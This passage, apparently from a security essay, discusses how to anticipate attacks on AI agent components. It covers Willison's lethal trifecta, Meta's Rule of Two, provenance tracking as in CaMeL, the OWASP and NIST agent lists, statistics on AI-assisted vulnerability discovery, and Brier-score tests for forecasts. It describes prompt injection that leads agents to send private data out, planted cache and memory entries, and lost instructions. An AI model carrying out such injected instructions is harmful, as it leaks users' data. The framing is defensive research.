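A team with no attack history can still examine how a system's parts work together. In June 2025, Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, someone who controls the content can get it to fetch the private data and send it away. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

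Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, builds on Willison's idea. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

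The email assistant from the first section has all three of Meta's properties, because it reads strangers' emails, searches a private mailbox and writes to a calendar. It meets Willison's conditions only if a calendar entry can reach an outsider, perhaps as an invitation. Meta's rule is broader because it covers damage as well as data theft. Willison still thought it too lenient in one respect, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data.

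The other approach is to label each piece of data with its source and have software check the label before a tool acts on the data. In CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. A supplier's email can provide a delivery date, but a request in it for the whole mailbox can't add a step to the plan. This resembles Hardy's remedy of 1988, in which the right to use a file is passed along with the file's name. Source tracking is not yet routine, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang still list retrieval that preserves each document's source among the field's open problems.

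The table checks the rules against the five stages. Willison's and Meta's rules share a column because they give the same results.

| Stage | Lethal trifecta and Rule of Two | Tracking where data came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizers | Not covered | Not covered |
| Retrieval | Covered | Covered |
| Tool calls | Covered | Covered |
| Caches | Planted answers, if the team treats the cache as untrusted input | Planted answers, if the cache keeps the labels |
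| Compressors | Planted text, but not rules lost by accident | Planted text, if the labels survive compression |

The rules work where an outsider's words reach the model. An unusual split into tokens changes how a model reads a text, but not where the text came from or what the agent can reach. An attacker can time a shared cache without planting any text or making an agent send a message. Compaction can delete a spending limit without any attacker, and can do so just as easily in an agent with only two of Meta's properties.

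The rules were not predictions even for the stages they cover, since all of them came out at least two years after Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks through retrieved text and tool outputs. They are useful because, before anyone has attacked a new component, a team can use them to check whether outsiders can write to it and what the agent could do next.

It is harder to tell how well the two rules separate dangerous designs from safe ones. Many of the most useful assistants read outside text, see private data and act, so a rule that flags all of them comes close to the first analyst's list of 20. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the designs that break either rule were later exploited. That count would give the rules a precision figure, like the one EPSS has.

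### Agent components on published lists

OWASP released a separate top ten for agents in December 2025. Six entries concern parts of a system: tools, identities and permissions, the supply chain, code execution, memory and context, and messages between agents. The other four describe what goes wrong, such as an outsider redirecting an agent's goals or a failure spreading from one agent to the next.

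In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on securing agents. It singled out hostile data that agents read, models that someone has tampered with, and models that pursue the wrong objective. These are causes of security problems rather than parts of an agent system, so no later attack could show that NIST had picked the wrong part.

Attackers have since exploited the kinds of products that OWASP had in mind. Garrity counted 28 newly exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. The products included agents, workflow automation tools and gateways that pass requests to models. In one case, attackers broke into Langflow, a tool for building agents. They collected login credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to reach other machines. Garrity finds it logical that attackers target such products, since they often hold privileged information and are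 easy to take over.

Langflow could count as a correct prediction for OWASP's entry on code execution, but it is weak evidence of foresight. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had added a different Langflow flaw to its catalog of exploited flaws in May 2025, seven months before OWASP's list came out, so a forecaster who only repeated earlier attacks would have been right too. The evidence on memory is weak for a similar reason. Two months after the list appeared, Microsoft reported that companies were planting entries in assistants' memories, but researchers had demonstrated the attack years earlier.

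Garrity's categories are whole products, so they don't show whether attackers went through a particular stage such as a cache. AI products also accounted for only 28 of the 495 total. Software for running websites accounted for 163 and devices at the edge of company networks for 68 (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

### Searching everything instead

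If AI can search every component for flaws before release, a company has less need to forecast which components attackers will target. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority" of this year's rise in recorded flaws to AI searches, according to Cornelißen.

The quality of the findings has also improved. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the program HAProxy, on the number of reports sent to the Linux kernel's security list. About two years earlier, the list received two or three a week. That later rose to around ten a week, and the increase came from worthless AI-written reports. By early 2026 the list was receiving five to ten a day, and most were correct. Different people had also begun to report the same bugs, and these duplicates arrived daily.

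At least three groups found the timing leak in prefix caches within weeks of one another. If independent discovery is becoming normal, a weakness in a new component may be found sooner than those in tokenizers and tool descriptions, which stayed unknown for a year or two. A developer who runs the search before release could make the lag negative, finding weaknesses before deployment without having to predict them. But attackers can run the same search, and they could also have found any bug that two honest people found separately.

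The evidence that AI has helped attackers is mixed. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in earlier years. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Garrity thinks AI has been overhyped relative to the evidence but expects to learn more as capable models spread.

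Google's threat researchers see a bigger change. They counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google*, an article by Greig (2026) for the news site The Record. The yearly rate rose by about two-thirds. The researchers attribute this mainly to attackers quickly turning serious published flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in previously unknown flaws. If they are right, finding a flaw early helps only when it is also fixed early.

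Fixing flaws depends on people, at least for now. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) warned that AI can find more flaws than analysts can verify and patch. Because of the volume of reports, the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, began handling those of low and medium severity in public in October so that more people could help.

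A search also needs a definition of failure. The timing leak in vLLM fitted an existing category of flaw, so a person or a model checking for known categories could have found it. But a summarizer that drops a rule is working as coded. Chen found the problem by first deciding that a lost rule counted as a failure and then writing tasks to measure it. AI can do both steps, but somebody has to ask for them, and a threat list that mentions lost instructions gives them a good reason to. Threat lists may therefore be more useful for guiding searches than for predicting what will be exploited.

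### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with dated predictions. For example, the Help Net Security headline forecast 66,000 flaws in 2026. By mid-November the count was above 100,000, which showed that the forecast was far too low. Predictions about agent components would need a longer period than the 30 days EPSS uses. Two years would be reasonable, since most of the lags in the earlier table are shorter.

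The test also needs a fixed list of components, which someone other than the forecasters should write. The list has to include components that may never become popular, or the test will repeat the published record's bias toward popular ones. It should also be specific enough to separate a prefix cache from a semantic cache, because a forecaster who could answer "inference" would almost always be right.

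Everyone has to agree beforehand on what counts as exploitation, because EPSS and VulnCheck differ widely on this. MITRE's grades would work as the definition, with separate predictions for attacks that researchers demonstrate on a realistic system and attacks that real attackers carry out.

Then comes the scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

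Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of components, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to component i, and oᵢ is 1 if attackers exploited it and 0 if they did not. A lower score is better, but it needs a baseline for comparison because even uninformative forecasts can score low when exploitation is rare. Jacobs and colleagues report a score of 0.0162 for EPSS and call it very low. Attackers exploited almost 8,000 of the 192,035 flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.040. The EPSS score was about 60% lower than that.

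In the invented example, a forecast that gives each of the 20 components a 10% chance of being exploited scores 0.090. If the second analyst gives 25% to each of the four components on the short list and 6.25% to each of the others, the score is 0.084, which is barely better. Luck could explain the difference, because a random list of four would include at least one of the two targets 37% of the time. A test would need many more than 20 components, or several rounds, and the nine stages with known dates are too few. Forecasters should also have to beat a forecast that repeats last year's attacks.

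Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Developers may fix the component, so that a good forecast looks wrong, or researchers may attack it because it is on the list, which can make a poor forecast look accurate. Forecasters could leave sealed predictions with a third party until the period ends, but then nobody could act on them. One compromise is to publish the predictions for a random half of the components and seal the rest. Forecasters would measure accuracy on the sealed half and compare it with the published half to see how much the warnings had changed. Anyone who found an actual flaw would still report it to the developer.
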